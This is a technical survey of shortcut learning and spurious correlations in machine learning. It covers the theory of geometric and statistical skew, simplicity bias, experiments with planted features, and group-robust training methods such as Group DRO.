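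Earlier work by Daniel Soudry and colleagues established what gradient descent does here if it runs forever. When a linear rule can separate the data, the weights approach the direction of the max-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. In the four-input task, examples where the features agree require

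core weight + spurious weight ≥ 1

and examples where they disagree require

core weight − spurious weight ≥ 1.

The smallest weights that satisfy both are 1 and 0, so the classifier ignores the spurious feature even if it matches the label 99% of the time. This simplified version of the cow problem produces no shortcut, so it must leave out something that real datasets contain.

### Geometric skew

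It leaves out that some examples are harder than others. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the norm that a classifier needs to fit images of handwritten digits from their core features alone, and found that it grows with the number of images. They suspect this is because larger datasets contain more of the rare, hard examples, but they don't derive the growth mathematically. The examples where the spurious feature disagrees with the label are a small minority of the data, so fitting them alone takes a much smaller norm than fitting the whole dataset. They call this gap a geometric skew.

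An invented example shows why the gap matters. Suppose a bird's shape has the value 1 for a typical waterbird and −1 for a typical landbird, but a few birds are hard to make out and have a value of only 0.2 or −0.2. The background has the value 1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose also that every hard bird is on its matching background. If there are ten hard birds and 95% of birds are on matching backgrounds, the chance of this is 60%.

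A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 5 to give the hard birds a margin of 1, so its norm is 5. The max-margin classifier for these data has a weight of 1.67 on shape and 0.67 on background. It also gives every training example a margin of at least 1, but its norm is only 1.80. The background supplies most of the margin for hard birds, so the shape weight only has to be large enough to outweigh the background for typical birds in the wrong place. On a hard bird with a mismatched background, the max-margin classifier's margin is 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.33, so it misclassifies a bird that the shape-only classifier would get right.

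Even when a core feature predicts every label, a model that relies on it may need large weights to fit some examples. With thousands of image features instead of one, the model can fit a minority of 56 images with little extra weight, which may amount to memorising them.

The theorem turns this into bounds. Let r be the norm needed to fit the minority from core features, divided by the norm needed to fit all the data from core features. If the spurious feature has the values 1 and −1, then, leaving out some small correction terms,

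1 − 2√r ≤ spurious weight ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example r is 0.2, so the weight must lie between 0.11 and 4, a wide range around the true value of 0.67. The bounds are more informative when r is near 0 or 1. As the minority shrinks, r approaches 0 and the spurious weight must be close to 1 or above. Reversing the spurious feature then subtracts about 2 from a margin that may have been only 1. As r approaches 1, the upper bound forces the spurious weight to 0.

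The theorem covers linear classifiers, and Nagarajan and colleagues used the same argument to interpret failures in a ResNet. In one test, they trained the network on photographs of cats and dogs, most tinted blue and a few green regardless of the animal, and then tested it on green photographs only. Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points or more, although the tint, like the red pixel in the cat and dog example, had no correlation with the label. They traced the failure to an invisible correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels.

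### Statistical skew

Because real training stops after a finite time, a separate problem arises even in the four-input task, where there is no geometric skew. At the start, every example has the same loss, so each affects the weights equally. All examples increase the core weight, while a fraction p increase the spurious weight and the remaining 1 − p decrease it, for a net effect of 2p − 1. If p is 0.95, the spurious weight initially grows 90% as fast as the core weight.

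The weight on the spurious feature can even grow faster than the weight on the core feature if the spurious feature has larger values. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves such a result for an approximation in which a very wide network behaves like a linear model. Early in training, the network learns the spurious part faster if the strength of that part, times a factor of the form 2α − 1, exceeds the strength of the core part.

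What happens next depends on the loss. Nagarajan and colleagues solved the four-input task exactly for the exponential loss, e^(−margin), which behaves much like cross-entropy. With t as training time (the number of steps times a very small learning rate), the solution is

core weight + spurious weight = ln(1 + 2pt)

core weight − spurious weight = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

For p = 0.95, these equations give the following values. The last column shows how large a mismatched spurious feature must be, relative to its size in training, to outweigh the core feature.

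| Training time | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious ÷ core | Size that overrules the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 | 4.1 times |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 | 8.8 times |

In Nagarajan and colleagues' solution, the spurious weight rises towards ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), about 1.47 here, and stays there, although they describe later training as slowly removing the spurious component. The spurious weight's share of the total shrinks because the core weight keeps growing, but only roughly as 1 / ln t, where t is training time. Increasing t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only halves that share. The correction is slow because the gradient of this loss shrinks as the margins grow, so the steps that correct the early imbalance are much smaller than those that created it.

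The harm in this task is mild because the core weight is always larger than the spurious weight, so the classifier gets all four inputs right, including the minority. It fails only if the spurious feature becomes stronger or the core feature becomes weaker at test time. A more general theorem shows the same slow decline in spurious reliance for any of the easy tasks without geometric skew. The decline is slower when the correlation is stronger, and there is no spurious reliance when p is 0.5.

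To test for this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues had to remove geometric skew from real images. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. Then they duplicated the images in the agreeing copy until it was ten times as large as the other. Duplicating an example changes how often gradient descent uses it but not the weights needed to fit it. Networks trained on the duplicated data were less robust to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced data, both for digits and for small colour photographs. The comparison is clean, but the photograph task used only 5,000 distinct images and overall accuracy was low.

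For the easy tasks, the upper bounds mean that linear models trained this way fail only if at least one of the skews is present. Nagarajan and colleagues do not extend this result to harder tasks, where they expect several other causes of failure.

### When the shortcut is simpler than the rule

In most photographs the background is probably simpler than the object, so simplicity bias still needs an explanation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarises a proof by Shah and colleagues that neural networks favour simpler decision boundaries, along with experiments in which networks learned simple features instead of complex ones that predicted the label better. Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work showing that networks with random weights favour simple functions before any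 training. The bias would then come from the network's design, particularly its activation functions, rather than from gradient descent.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow training from start to finish in a case where the difference in simplicity is exact. Each input has d coordinates, all +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two, here +1 if they differ and −1 if not. The third coordinate equals the label with probability 1 − λ, so λ is the expected share of minority examples, those where the third coordinate and the label differ. All other coordinates are random noise.

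Each of the first two coordinates matches the label exactly half the time, so a network can use them only by combining them. The third coordinate is useful immediately, and a rule that copies it is right on every majority example and wrong on every minority example.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A second layer of weights combines the neurons' outputs. The weights start small, and training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which here computes each step from a fresh batch of examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases.

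**Phase Ia** is very short. Some neurons start with a spurious weight whose sign conflicts with that of their output weight. Training flips the sign of these spurious weights, after which every neuron pushes the prediction towards the third coordinate.

In **Phase Ib**, the spurious weight and the XOR weight both grow at each step roughly in proportion to their current size plus a small constant. This constant is larger for the spurious weight by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms, which is a factor of about 100 with 10,000 coordinates. Nothing slows the XOR weight's growth yet, but by the end of this phase the third coordinate determines the network's answer on nearly all inputs.

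**Phase II** takes up most of training. The shortcut now lets the network classify majority examples correctly with high confidence, so the errors that drive training are close to zero on those examples, and there are too few minority examples to make up for it. The spurious weight grows more and more slowly, and the XOR weight nearly stops growing because little error remains from which the network could learn XOR.

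By the theorem, the network's accuracy at the end of Phase II is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, where C is a large constant. Both bounds hold with probability at least 1 − d^(−C). As d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority, where random guessing would get half right.

Training to this point takes about as many steps as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a spurious coordinate, a number Margalit Glasgow had worked out earlier. In one version of the theorem, the network sees far more examples than XOR alone requires and still fails to learn XOR.

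The most restrictive assumption is that λ is much smaller than 1 / log d, so the minority's share of the data must shrink towards zero as d grows. The theorem also assumes small initial weights, large batches, a small learning rate and a wide enough network. It applies to two-layer networks and to inputs made of +1s and −1s, with one core rule and one spurious feature. It doesn't cover what happens if training continues.

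Only Phase II needs the assumption about λ. In that phase, each step changes the spurious weight by approximately

learning rate × spurious weight × (1 − λ − c)

where c is the network's typical confidence in the shortcut, as a probability. Growth stops when c reaches 1 − λ, that is, when the network trusts the shortcut exactly as much as the shortcut deserves. If λ is vanishingly small, training ends before this happens. If λ is a constant such as 0.1, the network gets there and is left with a steady amount of error that the shortcut can't remove. The majority contributes (1 − λ) × λ and the minority λ × (1 − λ). All of this error pushes the XOR weight up.

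LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence for this case preliminary. In simulations with 100 coordinates, ten neurons and 5,000 fresh examples per step, several neurons learned XOR around step 500, after roughly 2.5 million examples, when λ was large enough. In further runs with 50 neurons, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly for larger λ. It still retained the spurious feature, as the neurons split into one set that used XOR and another that used the third coordinate.

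In a simplified model with one representative neuron, the XOR weight provably grows exponentially and eventually overtakes the spurious weight. The growth rate is 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ) / λ), so growth is slow when λ is small. A full proof for constant λ would need different techniques, because the minority's margins no longer cluster tightly around one value.

### Counting bits

Instead of following training step by step, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the end result as a compression problem. Suppose a sender must transmit the labels of N examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can transmit a model first and then use its predictions to shorten the labels. If the model gives the correct label a probability q, that label takes −log₂ q bits, which is the cross-entropy loss in different units. A better model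 shortens the labels but may itself take more bits to send. Leaving out the bits that even a perfect model would need for the labels, the expected total is

total cost = bits for the model + N × excess bits per label

The hypothesis is that a trained network behaves like the model with the lowest total. The model's own contribution to the total matters most when N is small, and the contribution per label matters most when N is large, so the preferred model changes as the dataset grows.

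In an invented example with three rules, the shortcut needs 50 bits and wastes 0.4 bits per label. A robust rule, which uses only the core feature, needs 250 bits and wastes 0.1 bits per label. The third rule identifies the environment an example came from and applies whatever pattern holds there. It needs 1,250 bits and wastes nothing.

| Examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Environment-reading rule | Cheapest |
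|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 260 | 1,250 | shortcut |
| 1,000 | 450 | 350 | 1,250 | robust rule |
| 5,000 | 2,050 | 750 | 1,250 | robust rule |
| 20,000 | 8,050 | 2,250 | 1,250 | environment-reading rule |

The robust rule takes 200 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.3 bits per label, so its total description length is shorter after about 667 examples. The environment-reading rule takes another 1,000 bits and saves a further 0.1 bits per label, so its total is the shortest after 10,000 examples. Between 667 and 10,000 examples, the network should generalise well to new environments. Beyond 10,000, more data makes it generalise worse, because the environment-reading rule depends on clues that a new environment may not provide.

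This window does not always exist. If the robust rule took 1,000 bits to describe instead of 250, it would never need the fewest bits in total. The environment-reading rule would overtake the shortcut at 3,000 examples, where both would need 1,250 bits in total and the robust rule would need 1,300.

Marty and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a modified version of Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell whether a digit was below 5. Each image belonged to one of two environments, which paired colour and label in opposite ways. In some versions, the rightmost column of pixels also held a watermark, drawn from a different bank of random patterns in each environment.

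In one set-up, a network could use either colour, the shortcut, or the digit's shape, the robust rule. A quarter of the images came from one environment and three quarters from the other, so colour alone predicted 75% of the labels, while shape predicted all of them. By the formula, relying on colour wastes about 0.81 bits per label. In a second set-up, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless, and a random 15% of labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 85% of them. But a network that had memorised the 100 watermark patterns could identify the environment and combine it with colour to predict every label, including the wrong ones.

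A model's complexity is hard to measure. To estimate it, Marty and colleagues made versions of the data in which only one feature was informative, trained networks on larger and larger portions, and added up the extra loss on new examples before the network had fully learned the feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples. They then predicted the dataset size at which the preferred feature should change. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on datasets of many sizes and shuffled one feature at a time to see how much accuracy depended on it.

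The networks changed from using colour to using shape, and from shape to watermarks, at close to the predicted sizes. Across versions with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The networks changed gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

This is good evidence for the theory, but only in a very simple setting. All the networks were of one type, with two hidden layers, and the task had two or three cleanly separated features. The prediction is also less independent of the outcome than the term "compression" suggests, since the experiment measured how compressible each feature was by training the same kind of network on it. The experiment shows that the speed at which networks learn features separately predicts which one they use when the features compete. That isn't obvious in advance, and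 LaBonte and Muthukumar's Phase II gives a reason why the result might have been different.

### Whether more data helps

Whether more data reduces geometric skew depends on which examples are added. In the bird example, enough data would eventually include hard birds on mismatched backgrounds, and the smallest-norm classifier would then put a weight of 5 on shape and 0 on background. But the smallest norm that fits the data was still growing across the dataset sizes that Nagarajan and colleagues measured. While it grows, adding data in the same proportions leaves the minority easier to fit than the whole dataset. Adding minority examples reduces this gap directly. Statistical skew depends on the strength of the correlation and the length of training, so more examples with the same correlation don't change it.

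The analysis of XOR and the description-length account mostly agree when λ is the same in both. They seem to conflict because the network in the XOR analysis fails despite ample data, while the description-length account predicts that a network abandons the shortcut once it has enough data. The table below uses LaBonte and Muthukumar's one-neuron model, with an initial XOR weight of 0.001, and the formula of Marty and colleagues, for a core rule that predicts every label and takes 200 bits more to describe than the shortcut.

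| Minority share (λ) | Training time until XOR overtakes the shortcut | Examples until the core rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 430 |
| 1% | 84 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 571 | 17,500 |

The columns use different units, so only the growth down each one can be compared. Each time the minority becomes ten times rarer, the wait becomes about five to seven times longer in both columns. In the theorem, λ shrinks towards zero as d grows, so the wait is longer than the training the theorem covers. The results still conflict on what happens after the wait, because the simplest model drops the shortcut entirely, whereas some neurons in the XOR simulations kept it.

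Even with unlimited data, whether a linear model trained with squared error relies on a spurious feature can depend on whether training penalises large weights. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* analyses a case where the label is a linear function of the core feature plus independent noise. With enough data and no penalty, the expected reliance on the spurious feature is exactly zero. Adding a penalty brings the reliance back, which fits the idea behind geometric skew that shortcuts help when training favours small weights.

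Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, reach a different conclusion for clustered data in which most examples belong to clusters that share the spurious feature. The model learns the directions of the large clusters faster, and those directions keep more influence after training converges, even in the limit of infinite data. Suppose one cluster holds 47.5% of the data and another 2.5%, their centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, and the variance within clusters is 0.1. The paper's formula then gives the large cluster's direction a weight of 0.83 and the small cluster's a weight of 0.20. If the variance is 0.001, the weights are nearly equal, at 1.00 and 0.96.

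The difference seems to come from the labels. When a linear function of the core feature reproduces the label up to independent noise, the spurious feature has no remaining error to reduce. In the clustered data the labels are +1 and −1, and no linear function matches them exactly for scattered inputs, so some error always remains, mostly in the large clusters.

More data does harm only in the description-length account, and only when a rule that depends on the environment predicts the labels better than the core rule. This can't happen in the easy tasks or the XOR task, where the core rule is assumed to predict every label correctly. But many real datasets contain labelling errors. If the pattern of errors differs between two hospitals, for example, then with a large enough dataset, the improvement in predicting labels outweighs the added complexity of learning which hospital each image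 came from.

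## Experiments with planted shortcuts

The proofs about gradient descent mostly concern small networks and simple data. To find out which pattern a larger network has learned, researchers build datasets and plant the useful features themselves. They train a network on the data, then change one feature at a time in the test examples and record how its answers change.

Randomising a feature gives each test example the value from another example picked at random, so the feature keeps its usual range of values but no longer predicts the label. Reversing it gives each example the value that went with the opposite label in training. With two equally common labels, a network that uses only this feature drops to 50% accuracy under randomisation and 0% under reversal, while a network that ignores it gives the same answers as before.

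However, measuring accuracy alone can miss a model's partial reliance on a spurious feature. Suppose both features are +1 or −1, and a classifier's score is twice the core feature plus the spurious feature. Randomising the spurious feature never changes an answer, because the core feature outweighs it, but it lowers many scores from 3 to 1. A careful test therefore compares scores as well as answers.

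Because only the planted feature changes in the example, any change in the output must come from it. This is much stronger evidence of what causes the model's output than a correlation between backgrounds and mistakes. But these experiments can't show how many real datasets contain a similar feature, or how well it predicts the labels there.

### One simple feature against many complex ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known early experiments of this kind. They use a simple feature and a complex feature, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. The simple feature is positive for one label and negative for the other, so a single cut-off separates the labels. Along the complex feature, the labels alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four cut-offs.

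One dataset had a single simple feature and 249 complex ones. The researchers trained a network with 2,000 hidden neurons on it and measured how well the network ranked examples with one label above examples with the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell from 1 to 0.5 when they randomised the simple feature, but stayed at 1 when they randomised all 249 complex features. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

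Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images. They joined handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, and randomising the vehicle had no effect on them. One of these networks could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was its only cue.

In a further dataset, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while every complex feature, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. The networks scored about 95% on new examples, and about 50% when the researchers randomised the simple feature. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings didn't help. Relying on the simple feature lowered accuracy by five percentage points even on the training distribution, where relying on a spurious feature often improves it.

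The networks in that experiment reached a training accuracy of between 98% and 99.9%, so they had fitted most of the exceptions. They had probably memorised them, since what they learned didn't carry over to new examples. This may be why the result differs from LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations of XOR, in which some neurons eventually learned the harder rule. Those simulations used fresh examples at every step, so memorising examples would not have helped.

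Networks could ignore the more complex features even when the difference in complexity was small. When Shah and colleagues combined one five-band feature with many seven-band features, each a perfect predictor, the networks used only the five-band one. Later experiments with other kinds of features also found partial reliance, so total reliance on one feature now looks like the extreme end of a range.

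### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied a feature's predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A network can use a highly available feature more than its predictivity justifies.

The simplest way to make a feature more available is to make its values larger. Take logistic regression with both weights at zero, a learning rate of 1, and one example with the label 1, a core feature of 1 and a spurious feature of 2. The predicted probability is 0.5, so the error is 0.5, and one step of gradient descent gives

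core weight = 0 + 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

spurious weight = 0 + 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1

Each feature contributes its weight times its value to the score, so the core feature contributes 0.5 and the spurious one contributes 2. The spurious feature is twice as large but contributes four times as much, because its size affects both the weight learned in the training step and the value that weight multiplies in the prediction. If the spurious feature is reversed in the next example, the score is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and the predicted probability is 0.18, so the model gets the example wrong.

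A linear model can recover from this. Doubling a feature and halving its weight leaves every prediction the same, so without a penalty on large weights, the best linear fit makes the same predictions however the features are scaled. Training can reach that fit if the two features disagree often enough. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased, but that a single hidden layer of nonlinear neurons was enough to produce a bias.

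In their main experiments, the researchers gave each example a core value and a spurious value, multiplied each by its own amplification factor, and embedded them along random directions in a list of 100 numbers. The sign of the core value matched the label 90% of the time. The training set had 3,200 examples, and the standard network had eight layers. Both features carry some information, so the best possible classifier may use both. The researchers therefore defined bias as the network's reliance on the spurious feature minus that of the best classifier. They measured it on a grid of 900 inputs that covered all combinations of the two values.

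When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could rely more on it even when it was less predictive. In one setting that produced a bias, the spurious feature was right 85% of the time and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias in that setting.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. With ReLU neurons, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ measures how far apart the two labels lie along it. A predictivity of 90% gives a μ of 1.28, and 85% gives 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the 85% feature once that feature's amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the 90% core feature. A feature with 60% predictivity needs about five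 times the core feature's amplification. The proof relies on several approximations, and the two sensitivities first differ in a ninth derivative, so the result predicts which feature has more influence but not how much more.

Enlarging a feature in an image has a similar effect to amplifying it. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour when the circle covered more pixels. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied more on it even if it was the less predictive of the two. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be partly why networks learn them so readily.

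They tested this on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background. These training sets had only 800 to 1,200 images, and most of the networks started from random weights. Pretraining on ImageNet helped, but the pretrained networks showed the same pattern.

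### When every feature predicts equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, had earlier made all the features equally predictive. In their training images, each label had its own colour, shape and size, so any one of these identified it. The test images combined the features freely. For example, if small objects had label 1 in training, triangles label 2 and blue objects label 3, a network's answer to a small blue triangle shows which feature it uses.

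A fully connected network, a convolutional ResNet-20 and a vision transformer all relied far more on colour than on any other feature. Scoring their answers by colour gave an accuracy close to 100%. Scoring them by any other feature gave 33% for the fully connected network and the transformer, which is what a network that uses only colour must get with three labels. The ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order.

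They then repeated the test on photographs of faces, with age, gender and ethnicity as the three features. All three kinds of network favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age, and the ranking held across ten runs from different starting weights. If the training labels in a real system happened to match ethnicity as well as they matched the intended feature, a network might well use ethnicity without being instructed to.

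The preference was weaker than the one for colour, though, and none of the three features fully explained the networks' high accuracy on ordinary test faces. The networks were probably also using something that nobody had labelled. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the result to skin colour, but they did not vary skin colour separately from other facial features. Age was also at a disadvantage, because they had to divide a continuous range into two classes, and people just above and below the line look much alike.

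To explain the ranking, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could memorise the labels for each feature in the drawings. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. This order matches the ResNet's preferences exactly and agrees with the description-length account of simplicity bias, although four features in one set of drawings are only weak evidence for it.

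Networks that started close to a solution based on shape did not always settle on it. The researchers trained networks to use shape, shifted their weights in a random direction, and resumed training on images in which every feature predicted the label. The further they shifted the weights, the more the networks switched to colour. Networks first trained to use colour kept using it even after large shifts.

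### What a network represents and what it acts on

Randomisation tests use only a network's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also examine its internal activity, but *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) gives good reasons not to assume that a network relies most on whatever this activity reflects most strongly.

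Researchers trained a small network to give two answers about a list of zeros and ones. One answer had to copy a single input, and the other had to report whether the sum of four different inputs was odd. The network got both right on every test example, but the easier feature, the copied input, accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. When the researchers kept only the two main directions of variation, the network still copied perfectly, but its answers about the sum fell to chance. Someone who plotted those two directions could easily conclude that the network had learned only the copying rule.

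The model made full use of the weakly represented feature. Shifting the model's internal activity along the direction for one feature could flip its answer about that feature on every example without affecting its answer about the other. The harder feature needed a smaller shift. Training the harder feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it, so learning order explained only part of it.

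The easiest feature to learn is not always the most strongly represented. With pictures of single objects, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though they learned colour faster. The difference disappeared in a task with three objects per picture and only two possible answers to each question. Results like these make it hard to infer a network's behaviour from the strength of its representations, or to apply a finding about one architecture to another.

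Strength does affect a model built on top of the network. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's internal activity, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers used both features equally when both were weak predictors, but relied much more on the easy one when both were strong predictors. A network that computes the core feature perfectly can therefore still bias a model built on it towards a shortcut.

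### Where shortcuts sit in a network

If a shortcut sat in one layer, a developer could repair that layer and leave the rest alone. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for such a layer by training parts of the same network on different data. In one task, they stamped a handwritten digit on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The digit was random in the clean version and matched the label in nearly every image in the skewed version. They divided each network into six blocks, the last being the final layer, and simultaneously trained some blocks on clean images and the others on skewed ones.

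The table gives results for a pretrained ResNet-18 tested on clean images. The last two figures are calculated from the share of the damage that Tsoy and Konstantinov report for each block.

| First five blocks trained on | Final layer trained on | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| clean images | clean images | 4.3% |
| skewed images | skewed images | 25.3% |
| skewed images | clean images | about 9% |
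| clean images | skewed images | about 4% |

Training only the final layer on clean images removes about three quarters of the damage. The earlier blocks must still carry most of the information about the object, even though the network trained entirely on skewed images uses it poorly. But a final layer trained on skewed images does almost no harm on top of blocks trained on clean images, presumably because those blocks have learned to discard the digit. The shortcut therefore needs both early blocks that pass the digit on and a final layer that uses it.

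No single block explained the whole effect in any of the four architectures tested. The location of the effect also depended on the spurious feature. In the ResNet, training the first four blocks on clean images removed about 85% of the damage from the digits. In CelebA, where the spurious feature was the person's gender, it removed only about 30%, and most of the rest depended on the fifth block. This may be because recognising gender takes more processing than recognising a digit. The difference between datasets also means that a repair aimed at certain layers may work on one and fail on another.

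### Camera and compression traces

Researchers can also plant features to test a suspicion about real data. An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 encoders and found that these numbers contain traces of the camera and of how software processed the file. For some encoders trained to match images with captions, a simple classifier given these numbers could distinguish six levels of JPEG compression with more than 80% accuracy. People often can't see these differences.

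The traces affected ordinary tasks. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used the encoders to find the matching photograph from the other type of camera. An encoder that was nearly perfect at this could fall below 85% when all the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the original photograph.

Ramos and colleagues could not establish the cause. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that the traces help to predict labels because people photograph and process different subjects differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between compression settings and labels was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet dataset and 0.067 in a larger version. Encoders trained on the larger version were also more sensitive to the traces. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so this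 comparison alone is weak evidence.

The effect is much stronger when the shortcut is planted. Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class and varied the share of training images that followed the assignment. When no images followed it, the settings could be predicted from the trained network's internal activity barely better than chance. As the share rose, the settings became easier to predict and interfered more with recognition. Accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same planted link. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, neither of which the researchers had linked to the labels.

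Early layers picked up the compression settings in every network. Deeper layers lost much of that information in a network trained on the original images, but kept it in one trained with a strong planted link. Detecting a trace in an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it.

Weak planted links caused no noticeable loss of accuracy on ordinary images. An association of 0.047 corresponds roughly to planting the link in 5% of images, so compression alone is probably a minor problem for networks trained on standard ImageNet. Camera settings may matter more for encoders trained on captions. In a large collection of captioned web images, the association between camera settings and the caption's topic was 0.255, but the figures are hard to compare because the number of categories differs.

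Here the researchers could weaken an existing link between camera settings and image topics. They chose three sets of 6.4 million images, with link strengths of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396, and trained encoders on each. Camera differences interfered most with recognition after training on the set with the strongest link, and tended to interfere least after training on the weakest. The encoders trained on the weakest link were also the best at recognising what the images showed. Some of that advantage may come from the choice of images, because the researchers strengthened the link by keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination of camera settings.

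## Training methods that use labelled groups or environments

Developers can sometimes label every training example with its group, such as waterbirds on land, or with its environment, meaning the conditions under which it was collected, such as a particular hospital. Group labels identify the spurious feature, whereas environment labels show only that conditions differed, so the training method has to detect which correlations changed.

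### Group DRO

Ordinary training gives little weight to a group as small as the 56 waterbirds on land. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest. Sagawa and colleagues choose the model parameters θ that minimise

max over groups g of (average loss of θ on the training examples in g)

Their algorithm gives each group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1 again. It then takes a gradient step multiplied by the group's weight. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 2. With η = 0.1, one update for each group changes the weights to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the losses stayed the same, ten such rounds would bring the weights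 to about 0.13 and 0.87. Shifting the weights gradually proved more stable than picking the single worst group at each step, as an earlier algorithm did.

With standard settings, Group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA, and both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. A large network can classify every training image correctly, which brings the loss close to zero in every group. The average loss and the highest group loss are then both close to zero, so it makes little difference which one training minimises.

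The remedy was regularisation, which here means anything that stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried penalising large weights 10,000 times more strongly than usual and, separately, stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Setting | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
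| Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

When a network can't fit all its training data, the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. Under ERM these are mostly in the small groups, so the strong penalty made performance on the worst group much worse. This fits the analysis of geometric skew, in which a shortcut lets the model fit most of the data with small weights.

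Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the Group DRO network with the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. With C = 2, the best value, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

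### Rebalancing the groups

A simpler method, upweighting, is to draw training examples from every group equally often. With each method tuned separately, upweighting reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, it reached 64.8%, below both ERM (66.4%) and Group DRO (77.7%). Upweighting sets the weights by group size, which may not match how hard each group is, whereas Group DRO adjusts them during training based on each group's loss.

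If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), some fixed set of weights can do as well as Group DRO, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the Group DRO problem. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and Sagawa and colleagues give a non-convex example with two data points where no fixed weights work. The best compromise has a worst loss of 0.6 across the two points, but every weighting produces a model with a worst loss of 1.0.

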